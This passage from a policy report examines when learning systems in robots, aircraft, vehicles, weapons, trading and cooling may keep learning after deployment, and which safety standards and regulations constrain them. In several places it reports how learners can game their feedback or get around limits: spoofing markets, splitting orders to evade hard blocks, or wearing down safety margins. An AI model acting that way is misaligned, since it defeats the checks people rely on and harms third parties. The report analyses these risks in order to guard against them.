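ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition absorbed much of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Under these rules, a robot can keep its distance and stop before it touches anyone, or it can touch people with too little force to injure them.

To keep its distance, the robot needs enough room to stop while the person keeps walking towards it:

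distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + margin

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the usual figure in these standards, and the robot moves at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 metres. The robot covers 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and 0.15 metres while braking. A margin of 0.1 metres for measurement error brings the required separation to 0.99 metres. With the same brakes, a robot moving at half the speed needs 0.59 metres, and one moving at twice the speed needs 2.02 metres.

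The sum doesn't include how the robot chooses its movements. A learner can try any route and speed, provided that the safety controller slows or stops the arm whenever the real distance gets too short. This is the outside monitor described earlier, and it depends on the same kind of assumptions. A heavier load lengthens the braking distance, so the engineer has to assume the heaviest load the learner might pick up. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in 0.4 seconds, so the robot would need 1.55 metres of separation instead of 0.99. A learner rewarded for speed may also run into the limit hundreds of times a day, which wears the brakes.

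For robots that may touch people, ISO/TS 15066 sets a maximum force for each region of the body, based on what causes pain. For the chest, it allows 140 newtons (roughly the weight of 14 kilograms) if the robot presses someone against a surface, and twice that in a brief impact. It gives no permitted value for impacts to the face or skull, so designers have to prevent them.

Engineers convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring. If the spring absorbs all the energy of the impact, the highest safe speed is

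*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

Here *F* is the permitted force, *k* is the stiffness of that part of the body, and *μ* is the product of the person's and the robot's masses divided by their sum. The robot's mass counts as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. For the chest, the specification uses a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 5-kilogram load may then move at up to 0.54 metres per second. With a 15-kilogram load, the limit falls to 0.45.

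If a fixed limiter keeps the arm below that speed, and the figures for the load and the body are right, the learner cannot make a blunt impact to the chest exceed the permitted force. This is a bounding guarantee in the sense used here, and a fairly good one, because an engineer can check it by driving the arm into a force gauge.

### How reliable the stop has to be

These limits protect nobody if the scanner, the safety controller or the brakes fail. As *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains, safety standards translate the size of a risk into a *safety integrity level* (SIL), and each level into measures that the developer has to take. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels. ISO 13849, which machine builders commonly use, has five *performance levels* from a to e. For safety functions in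 frequent use, they correspond roughly as follows:

| Safety integrity level | Performance level | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | b or c | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | d | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | e | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | none | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required performance level d by default, which means averaging less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years, of operation. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that a design meets that limit. A thousand robots running day and night would take 125 days, and the count would start again whenever the safety function changed.

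Engineers mostly reach these levels by design instead, using known failure rates for relays and sensors and building the safety function twice. According to DGUV Test, if one channel fails, the other keeps people safe, and the system detects the fault and goes into a safe state. Two copies of a learning camera system wouldn't provide the same protection if both learned from the same images, because both might stop detecting orange vests at the same time. Software design errors don't follow a failure rate as hardware faults do, so the standards prescribe how to specify, write, review and test the program, but a learning system keeps changing after that work is finished.

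IEC 61508 barely addresses AI. The 2010 edition lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, and gives the same rating to software that reconfigures itself while running. A developer may still use either technique if they justify the choice, and the AI rating doesn't cover tasks other than fault correction, such as detecting people. DGUV Test noted in 2021 that none of the main safety standards contained concrete requirements for AI. Beckers (2025), in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, adds that the standards' methods apply only in part to AI, and that nobody can test every situation an AI system might meet.

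ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, classifies uses of AI by how close the AI is to the safety function. At one extreme the AI makes decisions within the function, as the camera learner does. At the other it is so well separated that it can't affect the function, as with the movement learner if its scanner and controller are truly independent. The report also classifies AI technology by whether developers can assure it with existing safety standards, with additional methods, or with no known method. A camera learner that can change in any way probably belongs in the last group, even if a frozen version of the same network belongs in the middle one. The report gives only guidance, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a three-part specification meant to supply requirements and worked examples as well.

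In the meantime, Beckers recommends using AI as an *assistance function*, which works alongside the required safety devices and doesn't count towards the required risk reduction. The camera learner could then trigger extra stops but never cancel one the scanner triggered. If the learner stopped recognising orange vests, the scanner would still halt the arm. This is a reasonable job for a learner, provided unnecessary stops don't create new dangers, for instance by jerking a load loose. Workers may also get used to the early stops and come closer than they otherwise would. DGUV Test warns against this kind of false security, and a learner could make it worse if its early stops gradually became less reliable.

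### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It allows learning in safety functions but requires an outside assessment and limits what the learning may change.

A notified body must assess any safety component that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and performs its safety function "using machine learning approaches". It must also assess any such system built into a machine, but not the whole machine. The camera learner therefore needs an assessment, but the movement learner alone doesn't trigger one. Conventional devices that detect people are on a less strict list. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), makers of products on that list can certify compliance themselves if they fully apply harmonised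 standards that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise they need a notified body too.

The Commission has to consider how reversible the possible harm is when it decides which products belong on these lists. It can also put a seriously risky product on the stricter list because methods for assessing a new technology are still uncertain. This makes the first criterion more explicit than it is in the medical rules, but the criterion affects only who checks the machine and doesn't determine whether it may learn.

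Annex III contains the limits on learning itself:

| What Annex III requires | What it means for the packing arm |
|---|---|
| The risk assessment covers hazards that are foreseeable from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour | The maker has to work out before sale what the arm might learn to do |
| The control system causes no actions "beyond its defined task and movement space" | The arm may find a faster route to a box, but may not start reaching across the aisle |
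| Neither the machine nor its operators can change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation | The learner may not shorten the 0.99-metre protective distance |
| It is possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe | Someone has to be able to intervene, whatever the arm has learned |
| Software-based safety systems can record data on their safety-related decisions, and the maker keeps the data for a year | An investigator can reconstruct why the arm failed to stop |

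The rule on settings is the most important one for safety functions. It nearly puts them off limits to learning controllers, but it forbids only changes that could lead to a hazard. A controller that could lengthen the protective distance but never reduce it below 0.99 metres might comply. Compliance would be very difficult for a controller that could change how it recognises people, because nobody could rule out a dangerous change in advance.

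The Regulation also requires a five-year log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded since the sale. This suits reviewed updates, which arrive as numbered versions. What to log is less clear when a safety component changes itself every night without an upload. Because the Regulation counts a change as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, planned learning doesn't trigger a new assessment on that ground. Much therefore depends on how precisely the manufacturer described the learning before the sale.

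The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed parts of the AI Act, also moved most of that Act's requirements for AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission still has to write them into Annex III, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, the rules in the table apply without the AI Act's more detailed requirements.

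The amendment also clarifies that whether AI performs a safety function under the AI Act depends on the purpose its provider intends. Optimising performance or adding convenience doesn't count as a safety function, and this exclusion fits the packing arm's movement learner. A maker can't escape the rules by calling a person detector a convenience feature, because the Act's definition of a safety component also covers any part whose failure endangers people.

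### Does "self-evolving" include frozen models?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and experts disagree about whether the phrase covers a model that its maker trains and then freezes. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it does, because the law covers behaviour that comes from machine learning whether or not the learning continues after the sale. On this reading, a frozen network that detects people would need to be assessed by a notified body.

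Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, reads the phrase as describing self-learning, which the Regulation limits. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, lists machine learning in safety functions and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties, which allows for a system that has the first without the second.

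The wording favours the narrower reading. If every machine-learning model were self-evolving, the phrase "using machine learning approaches" would have been enough. Annex III also refers to a machine's learning phase and to the intended evolution of its behaviour after it reaches the market. An explanatory passage in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the compromise text that preceded the final law, describes machines that can "learn to perform new actions". Intertek's better argument is about purpose, since a frozen network can also fail in ways its maker can't foresee, and an outside check would be useful there too.

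An official answer may take a while. The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported in November 2026 that the editors had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The guide won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, as officials note in the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025).

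The dispute matters for frozen systems and reviewed updates, but not for learners, which need an outside assessment on either reading. On the broad reading, a maker that freezes its person detector still needs the assessment, which removes one incentive to freeze it. For now, this makes less practical difference than it might, because a frozen person detector is still a device for detecting people, and without harmonised standards that cover its AI, the maker would need a notified body on either reading. The dispute may also affect few products, since a standards official told the 2025 meeting that few machines appeared to use AI-based safety systems.

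### Hazards that the limits miss

Limits on force and distance protect people from the robot's body more than from what it is holding. The chest limit of 140 newtons is set for blunt contact, and the same force behind a knife can kill. ISO/TS 15066 also limits pressure for this reason, but no useful knife could meet that limit, so the robot has to stay away from people or carry the blade in a guard.

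Keeping people at a distance protects them from a knife held by a robot, but not from every load. If an arm carries an open pan of hot oil, an emergency stop may throw the oil at the person whose approach caused the stop. A controller that learns movements affects this risk even if it has no role in the safety function, because it sets how fast the pan moves and how firmly the gripper holds it. The Machinery Regulation requires that no piece held by a machine fall or be ejected. To guarantee this with a learning controller, the maker would have to add a lid or fixed limits on acceleration and grip.

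Balancing robots raise a different problem because switching them off doesn't necessarily make them safe. Under the Regulation, a machine normally cuts the power to its motors once it has stopped, but a two-legged robot that does so falls over. If it weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, the fall releases about 530 joules. That is more than 300 times the roughly 1.6 joules that the spring calculation allows for an impact to the chest, although only part of the energy would reach a person underneath. A robot 1.6 metres tall can also fall on someone standing outside the 0.99-metre distance.

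The Regulation allows an operational stop that leaves the power on, provided the machine monitors and maintains the stop. The robot can then stand still or kneel, but only while its balance controller works, so keeping upright becomes a safety function. If the balance controller is a learner, choosing movements is no longer separate from protecting people. A maker could restore that separation by freezing the balance controller and letting a learner decide only where the robot walks, although that wouldn't help if the battery failed. ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright.

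The assumptions behind the numbers are weaker in homes. The pain data behind ISO/TS 15066 came from adults, and the assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second is too low for a child running down a hallway. A toddler may crawl below the scanner's beam or put a finger into a joint. Factories can train their workers and mark the floor, whereas under the Council's text manufacturers are to allow for consumers' lack of knowledge and experience. A home robot has no obvious "defined task and movement space" if its owner expects it to tidy any room and learn new chores.

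The Machinery Regulation may not cover a home robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is presumably such an appliance, but it is harder to say whether a general-purpose humanoid is. If it is, neither the compulsory assessment nor the limits in Annex III would apply. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots in homes. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on AI in robots, describes the standard's emphasis on reliable sensors and on checking decisions with several kinds of sensing.

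Better sensing still wouldn't prevent harm that doesn't involve a collision. Suppose a home robot learns to calm a crying two-year-old by handing over whatever the child points at, and one day the child points at a bottle of bleach. Limits on force, speed and distance wouldn't stop the robot from handing it over slowly and gently, without touching anyone. A fixed list of forbidden objects might, but only if the robot reliably recognised them. The recognition system would then perform a safety function, and the case for freezing it would be the same as for the camera that has to recognise people in orange vests.

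## Where is learning in use already ruled out or restricted?

The Machinery Regulation lets a controller learn within fixed limits. Aviation regulators are stricter, and so far they are preparing to approve only AI that stopped learning before it entered service. Rules on road vehicles and weapons restrict learning mostly by setting requirements that apply after a system changes. Some of these restrictions could end once there is a good way to test systems that keep learning, but others rest on objections that no test could resolve.

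### European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) excludes online learning from Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is guidance for companies that want approval for safety-related systems in aircraft, air traffic control, maintenance and airports. It covers only models that are "frozen" when EASA approves them, and it also excludes reinforcement learning and the most autonomous systems.

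The gap in EASA's guidance does not ban learning in use. The agency describes Issue 02 as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance, so a company could in principle propose its own way to show that a system that keeps learning is safe. But it would have to persuade the agency without any agreed method.

EASA went further in NPA 2025-07, a proposed rule published in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article about the proposal, EASA says that learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. It expects developers to train models offline and introduce new versions through controlled and documented changes, so each new version is a reviewed update. EASA also calls this boundary deliberate, so it probably left systems that learn in use out of Issue 02 on purpose.

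The proposal is not yet law. Public comments closed in March 2026, and according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA still had to respond to them in September. A second proposal will then fit the general rules to each area of aviation. The terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* base the whole task on Issue 02, so the final rules will probably also assume a frozen model.

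In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent during operation. Neither requires learning in use. A developer can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before its first flight, and a frozen system can fly with nobody supervising it. EASA's announcement mentions no change to the limit on learning during operations.

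### Why Europe excludes learners

EASA deals with the danger of an irreversible air crash separately, so that danger does not seem to explain its restriction on learning in use. Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level according to what its failure could cause, from A (a catastrophe) down to D (a minor effect, such as slightly more work for the crew). For now, EASA will accept components based on supervised learning, which train on examples with known answers, only at level C or below. For components trained on examples without known answers, the limit is level D. These caps apply to frozen models too, because nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the objectives at the highest levels.

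The guidance excludes any program that keeps learning, even one at level D whose worst mistake would be a nuisance. The severity of the harm therefore can't be the main reason for the exclusion.

Learning in use is probably restricted because approval depends on evidence gathered beforehand. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes how DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires engineers to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and back again. This assumes that the same input always gives the same output. Even a frozen machine learning model can't be traced this way, because no requirement specifies its weights.

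EASA's substitute is *learning assurance*, in which the developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training data represent them, and checks the finished model on separate test data. A model that learns in flight would train on whatever it encounters, and every change would need a new check. EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, is developing an AI standard, ED-324, and was aiming to finish it in December 2026.

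Systems that keep learning might still be usable in aviation where people check everything they produce. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) suggested that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A learning system that proposes inspection schedules might meet this condition, provided that an engineer checks each schedule thoroughly instead of approving it out of habit.

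### The American distinction

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes *learned AI* from *learning AI*. Learned AI is static and remains under its designer's direct control, while learning AI adapts in the environment where it operates. A reviewed update counts as learned AI because the designer controls each new version.

Developers used machine learning to build the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, but its models stay fixed in flight. These models weigh the risks of different manoeuvres, whereas the system's predecessor relied on rules that engineers designed around particular scenarios. Aviation can therefore gain a good deal from machine learning without using systems that learn in flight.

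The FAA wants separate assurance methods for static AI and for AI that keeps learning, and admits that industry lacks a method for AI in general. It particularly worries that a learning system may adapt in ways that end up "weakening their original safety profile", as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. According to *Static vs. Dynamic*, a blog post on the roadmap, the FAA expects work on assuring learning AI to remain in a discovery phase for more than three years. The roadmap dates from 2024, so the question would stay open until at least 2027.

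The FAA also insists that AI is "not accountable for anything". The designer and the maintainer are accountable, unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere, and the designer must be able to show that the system performs acceptably. The designer of a system that keeps learning in service would have to answer for behaviour that didn't exist when the aircraft left the factory, and could offer little evidence in advance that this behaviour would be acceptable.

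### The X-15 crash

Aircraft that adjusted their own controls are much older than these documents. The best-known failure involved the X-15, an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space in the 1960s. Control surfaces have little effect in very thin air, so the controls have to respond strongly to any error, but the same response in thick air would shake the aircraft apart. Engineers call the strength of the response the *gain*. A gain of 2 moves the tail surfaces by two degrees when the nose is one degree off.

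Most designers handle this with a frozen system, a table of tested gains for different speeds and altitudes. The third X-15 instead used the Honeywell MH-96, which adjusted its own gains. It raised the gain until it detected the start of a rapid oscillation, then lowered it slightly, so the pilot always had nearly the strongest safe response. It was a very simple learner, with one gain each for pitch, roll and yaw and a fixed rule for changing them.

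On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the controls as Michael Adams climbed to about 81 kilometres. The aircraft drifted off its heading. Adams apparently misread an instrument, turned the aircraft further off its heading, and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 36 kilometres, upside down and diving, and then began to oscillate in pitch. The air became more than ten times denser on the way down, so the MH-96 needed to reduce the gain, but the oscillation prevented it from doing so. The aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

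The accident board attributed the loss of control mainly to distraction, the misread instrument and possibly vertigo, though the crash is often remembered as evidence against adaptive control. The MH-96 didn't start the emergency, but it probably removed the pilot's last chance of surviving it. The board's two main recommendations were to show the aircraft's heading in the ground control room and to screen pilots for susceptibility to vertigo.

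The system had also worked well until then. The aircraft had survived 64 flights, but by the rule of three, that record shows only a loss rate below about one flight in 21. None of those flights had tested the gain changer in an inverted dive after a spin.

In 2010, the control engineers Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight with a modern adaptive controller, designed with a mathematical proof of stability. It kept the simulated aircraft under control in conditions where the older MH-96 failed. This suggests that the fault lay in a particular update rule rather than in adaptation in general. However, the engineers knew which emergency their controller had to handle, unlike the designers of the MH-96.

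### Neural networks that learned in flight

In the mid-2000s, NASA tested a neural network that learned during flight on a modified F-15 fighter. The network compared the aircraft's response with that of an ideal model and adjusted the controls to reduce the difference. The case for learning in use is strongest here, because a damaged aircraft may behave in a way that no table of control gains covers, and the pilot can't wait for a reviewed update.

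Software simulated the damage by holding one of the tail surfaces still, which makes the aircraft roll when the pilot only wants to raise or lower the nose. Pilots then tried to fly in formation with another aircraft, with and without the network's help. The NASA engineers Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that, with the network learning, the pitch response generally improved, but the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections make the swinging worse.

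These tests showed that a network can learn usefully during a flight, but also that it can improve one thing while making another worse. They are weak evidence about safety in service because NASA restricted the range of speeds and altitudes, the pilots knew that a failure was coming, and they could cancel the simulated damage and return to the conventional controls. An airline pilot with a real jammed tail surface couldn't cancel the damage, but might still be able to fall back on the conventional controls.

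In later experiments on an F/A-18, NASA used much simpler adaptive controllers, some with only one adjustable number each for pitch and roll. An engineer can inspect so few numbers and set an upper limit on each, as with the hospital alarm's threshold.

### Road vehicles

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a carmaker needs *type approval*. An authority approves a type of vehicle, and the maker must then ensure that every vehicle it builds conforms to that type. American carmakers instead certify their own vehicles against federal standards. The basic principle of type approval isn't specifically about learning, but a car that learns to brake or steer differently may no longer match the approved type.

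UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, covers vehicle software updates. The manufacturer must keep a record of every software version in an approved system, including data to confirm that the software in a car is the recorded version. Before an update, it must assess whether the change affects anything the authority approved. If so, the manufacturer may need to have the approval extended or get a new one.

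The Regulation was written for software changes made by the manufacturer. If the network that steers a car updated its weights overnight through learning, the software would no longer match the recorded version, and nobody would have assessed the change. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each learned locally would soon contain 100,000 unrecorded versions. The Regulation therefore comes close to ruling out learning in approved functions, although its purpose was to control updates and prevent tampering. A car can still learn its owner's favourite seat position or radio station.

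The industry's usual practice fits these rules. A carmaker collects recordings from customers' cars, trains a new version centrally and sends it out. If people approve the version, it counts as a reviewed update.

In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a draft global regulation on automated driving systems. The draft relies heavily on a *safety case* (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe), audits of the maker's safety management, and monitoring on the road. A safety case is more flexible than a fixed list of tests, and a maker could in theory write one for a system that keeps learning. But the argument would have to cover every way the system might change, which is hard without a bounding guarantee. A speed limit near pedestrians might provide one for some collisions, but it wouldn't help if learning caused the car to stop recognising pedestrians.

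### Weapons

The US Department of Defense allows weapons that learn, but the 2023 edition of its Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons requires a system to be tested and evaluated again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The testers must confirm that the system has kept its safety features and still works as intended.

How restrictive this is depends on how small a change requires a new test. Suppose a patrol drone adjusts its target recognition after every mission, and a proper test takes a week. If every adjustment requires a test, the drone can either fly once a week or store what it learns for an occasional reviewed update. If only large changes require one, small untested adjustments could add up to a large change, as they did in the diagnostic software that Feng and colleagues simulated.

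In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It reasoned that the laws of war require commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters and judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, which they can't do without knowing roughly what the weapon will do. A weapon that keeps learning after its last test would have trouble meeting the ICRC's standard, but so would a weapon that no longer learns if nobody understands it.

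The ICRC also recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it considers letting machines make life-and-death decisions wrong. This objection applies whether or not the weapon learns, and better testing wouldn't answer it.

China has made learning part of its definition of an unacceptable weapon. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, it listed five characteristics of the weapons it was concerned about. One was "evolution", meaning the device learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. Another was that nobody can stop the device once it has started. China later described unacceptable weapons as those with all five characteristics, so a ban on them would not cover a weapon that learns but can be stopped.

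The Geneva talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, proceed by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. In 2019 the participating states endorsed a principle much like the FAA's, that people must remain responsible because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The expert group was mandated to prepare elements of a possible instrument for the Convention's review conference in November 2026. No binding treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force in early December 2026. The general laws of war still apply, and states that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of any new weapon, but it is less clear when a weapon that has changed itself counts as new.

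### Which restrictions could lapse

| Restriction | Status | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's Issue 02 covers only frozen models | Gap in non-binding guidance | Guidance on learning in operation |
| EASA's proposed rule excludes learning during certified operations | Outright, but provisional and not yet law | An assurance method that EASA accepts |
| The FAA leaves learning AI to research | Postponement | A proven assurance method |
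| UN Regulation No. 156 requires recorded and assessed software versions | Indirect, and close to a ban for approved functions | A way to approve a whole range of versions |
| Directive 3000.09 requires retesting after changes | Condition on use | Nothing needs to end, but faster tests would make it easier to meet |
| ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons | Outright, but only a recommendation | A particular weapon could escape it if people could predict its effects |
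| ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people | Outright, but only a recommendation | No technical improvement |

Most of these restrictions exist because test results no longer apply once a system changes, and because there is no agreed method for assessing systems that keep learning. European notified bodies refuse by default to certify medical devices that keep learning for the same reasons. The risk of irreversible harm matters mainly because it raises the standard of evidence. It doesn't explain well why a rule would treat a minor aid for pilots the same way as a flight control system.

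Regulators may also have a practical reason to treat all learning systems alike. A rule based on whether a model is frozen is easy to check, but one based on how far it might drift requires a judgment about each system. Excluding all learning systems has little downside while few applicants want to certify one. The downside grows if only a controller that adapts within seconds could save a damaged aircraft.

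For such a controller, "better methods" would have to mean more than longer tests, because the damage it is meant to handle is rare and varied. Nothing in the X-15's 64 earlier flights pointed to the dive that destroyed it. A regulator could more plausibly accept a learning controller whose corrections stay within fixed limits, with a conventional controller ready to take over. Even that would be hard to certify, because the conventional controller might be unable to fly a seriously damaged aircraft.

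## Which tasks fail when the criteria are combined?

The test below combines the three criteria. It is this report's own proposal, and no regulator has adopted it. It starts from the worst harm a learner could plausibly do before someone notices and corrects its mistake, counting every repetition.

- If that harm is irreversible, the system may learn only inside a bounding guarantee that covers it. Without such a guarantee, the task is off limits.
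- If the harm is reversible and errors show up quickly and truthfully, the system may learn, with monitoring and rollback.
- If the harm is reversible but feedback is slow or false, the system may change only through reviewed updates.

Irreversibility is the first criterion to apply, because even fast feedback comes too late for the first person a system kills. Tasks that are off limits and tasks restricted to reviewed updates both need learning in deployment switched off. It can resume once feedback improves if the harm is reversible, but irreversible harm requires a safety guarantee. A task that can cause several kinds of harm falls under the strictest restriction any of them requires, unless its designers can split it into parts that don't affect each other.

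### Ranking content

Companies already let ranking systems learn continuously. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes one that ByteDance built for uses such as short-video feeds and online advertising. Widely used software for neural networks keeps training separate from use, so a model can't learn from customers' reactions in real time. ByteDance's system trains on those reactions as they come in, and its engineers accepted some loss of reliability to make that possible. Their choice is sensible if a failure usually just makes a feed less interesting.

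Music and shopping recommendations pass the test. A bad suggestion wastes a few minutes or leads to a purchase that the shop can refund, and users react within seconds by skipping or clicking. The operator should still check the clicks against the opinions of a random sample of users.

Open video feeds are a harder case. If a teenager with an eating disorder watches extreme diet videos to the end, the learner counts each one as a success and shows more of them, and the damage may be permanent. A frozen filter that removes such videos beforehand is only a weak guarantee. If 1,000 of a million videos are dangerous and the filter catches 99% of them, ten remain. Random selection would almost never show one of the ten, but a system that has learned what this teenager watches could show all of them in an evening.

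A real guarantee would require people to check every video in the collection, which a service for small children might manage. Without that check, a feed for vulnerable users is off limits to a system that keeps learning in deployment. This is far stricter than current practice, and anyone who thinks feeds very rarely cause lasting injury will find it too strict.

### Automated trading

The best-known trading failure involved a system that didn't learn. On 1 August 2012, faulty code at the American broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, according to the SEC (2013), the US securities regulator. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Losses grew so fast that even a prompt reaction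 would have been expensive. The firm needed an automatic limit, but its controls couldn't stop orders that exceeded its own capital thresholds.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, describes such limits. Firms must have *hard blocks*, which stop any order above a set price, value or volume, and which traders can't override on their own. ESMA also warns against splitting a large order to get around a block, and expects firms to check the total as well as each part. This check matters more for a system that keeps learning, because it might discover order splitting by trial and error.

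A cap on the size of the firm's holdings doesn't cap its losses. An algorithm that may hold at most €10 million of shares, and loses 1% each time it buys and sells that amount, will lose about €10 million in a hundred rounds. The firm also needs to halt trading when accumulated losses reach a fixed limit, and to allow for prices that jump before the halt takes effect. Within those limits, the firm has agreed to risk the money and can see losses at once, so its own losses are no reason to bar the algorithm from learning in deployment.

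Market manipulation is different because the learner's own feedback rewards it. An algorithm that is selling an asset may learn to push the price up first by placing buy orders and cancelling them before they are filled. Traders call this spoofing, and it is illegal. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, warns that a self-learning algorithm could start spoofing without anyone intending it. Competing algorithms could also learn that price cuts only provoke more price cuts, and settle on prices that are too high for everyone else. Hard blocks don't prevent either behavior, since the orders can be of ordinary size. AFM adds that later training may weaken safeguards that worked at first.

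The harm is financial and in principle reversible, but repaying everyone who traded at a distorted price is rarely practical. Under the test, false feedback means that the part of the system that decides how to place and cancel orders may receive only reviewed updates. ESMA similarly lists retraining among the changes after which a firm should consider testing again, and warns that small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change.

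A firm could still let a model learn to predict prices while fixed rules turn its predictions into orders. In 2023, AFM found that the algorithms it examined worked roughly this way. They used models to predict prices, could take only a limited range of actions, and did not use reinforcement learning.

### Cooling and the power grid

Controllers for cooling systems and for power grids can use much the same methods, but they get opposite results.

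*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a controller on the cooling plants of a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every day the controller retrained on all the data so far and then resumed control of the plants, so it counts as a system that keeps learning in deployment unless someone approved each day's version. It used about 9% less energy than the usual rule-based controller at one site and 13% less at the other.

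The controller worked under two kinds of limit. Limits on its commands, such as the range of a temperature setting, held with certainty. Limits on what the sensors would later read could only be predicted, so the controller rejected any action for which

*μ* + *ασ* > *u*

where *μ* is the predicted reading, *σ* the uncertainty of the prediction, *α* a caution factor and *u* the limit. Suppose the water must stay below 8°C and *α* is 2. A predicted 7.2°C with an uncertainty of 0.3 passes, because the sum is 7.8. With an uncertainty of 0.5 the sum is 8.2, and the controller has to choose something else. This protects the building only if the predictions are right, and they come from the same model that changes every day. The firmer protection lies outside the learner, in the building's own control system, which checks each command and can alter it.

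Google uses similar layers in its data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, list eight safety mechanisms, including limits set by the operators, a second check by the local control system, and an automatic return to fixed rules. Energy efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later, as the training data grew. The post doesn't mention who approved new versions, so the improvement may have come through a series of reviewed updates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the two-building trial as field evidence for reinforcement learning but not Google's system, because no public primary source confirms that it used the technique. Neither project compared a learning system with a frozen copy, so it isn't clear how much of the saving required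 learning in deployment.

When cooling fails, servers normally switch themselves off before they are damaged, so the main harm is lost service, which can be considerable. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago stopped trading on CME's derivatives markets for more than 10 hours (Insurance Journal, *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage*, 2025). The data centre's owner blamed staff and contractors for not following the procedure for draining cooling towers before a freeze, according to Almeida and Carpenter's *CME data centre outage caused by human error, CyrusOne says*. The exchange didn't switch to its backup site because early information suggested the outage would be short. Fast feedback can therefore still mislead people about how serious a failure is.

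A system that keeps learning may run the cooling for servers, because lost service can mostly be compensated, temperatures are easy to measure, and fixed rules can take over. If the servers handle emergency calls, the worst harm is irreversible, so the limits on the system and the fallback to fixed rules have to be good enough to count as a guarantee.

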